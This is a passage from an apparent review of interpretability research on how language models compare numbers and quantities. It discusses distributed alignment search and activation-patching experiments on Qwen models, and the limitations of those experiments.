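*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. It studies questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. In Qwen3-4B-Base, DAS was more successful with the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units than with the two lengths converted to a common scale. On ordinary questions where the lengths were nearly equal, the signs of these two differences explained 76.3% of the variance in the model's preferences, compared with 3.5% for the two lengths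 on a common scale. The DAS subspaces had 512 dimensions each, which is large enough to allow shortcuts. They also represent differences the model had already computed, so patching the subspaces doesn't show how the model computed those differences.

### Changing one number in a comparison

Of these studies, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying a relation between two activations while keeping the pair natural. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The numbers varied independently, except that they had to differ by a minimum amount and start with different digits, so almost any pair of values can occur in an ordinary run.

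The model reads the first number before the second. In layer 14, one attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream then contains roughly

v₁ f₁(first number) + v₂ f₂(second number)

Here v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction. The researchers used DAS to find v₁ in the head's output, and took v₂ to be the direction of greatest variation in layer 13.

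A patch replaces the distance along v₁ with its value from a run that had a different first number and the same second number. For example:

| Run | First number in the prompt | Second number in the prompt | First number along v₁ | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Base | 15 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Patched | 15 | 30 | 60 | 15 |

The patched model should output "15", the smaller number in its prompt, because the patch makes the first number look larger and the model then copies whichever number comes first. Successful patches did have this effect. This output is informative because the patch did not insert "15". Simply transferring the source run's answer would have produced "60".

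The head copies from the first number's position, which the model processes before the second number, so the copied information cannot already contain the result of the comparison. The head also attends to that position whatever the first number is.

Within the plane of v₁ and v₂, the patched state is natural, because the source run produced the same point for 60 and 30. Patching the whole plane was about as effective as patching the whole residual stream at that position in layer 14. This is evidence against a dormant direction, because patching one would have an effect that patching the whole residual stream does not.

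Hindupur and colleagues then moved the activation around the plane. The probability of the model's answer stayed constant along lines roughly parallel to the boundary between "first is larger" and "second is larger". The value of the first number at which the answer changes therefore depends on the second number, as a comparison requires.

On ordinary inputs, they also found MLP neurons that respond to which of the two numbers is larger. Some in layer 14 compare the numbers only within a limited range. Others in layer 15 respond across the whole range, positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it is smaller. Holding 12 of these neurons at their unpatched values made patches in the plane much less effective. Because the neurons' normal behaviour agrees with the intervention results, this is the best evidence among these studies that a model compares two activations.

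The test is still not fully natural. The plane covers only two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions, and the others still come from the run with 15. Even if the researchers replace the whole vector at the second number's position, the first number's position still holds 15, so the combination across positions may be unnatural. All the scored patches were meant to change the answer, so none served as a control that should leave it unchanged, although the sweep across the plane partly fills this gap.

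The researchers acknowledge that DAS may have found a shortcut, and that they showed only that the plane is sufficient for changing the answer, not that it is necessary for producing it. With three numbers, patches changed too few answers for the same measure to be useful, so the researchers measured shifts in the logits instead.
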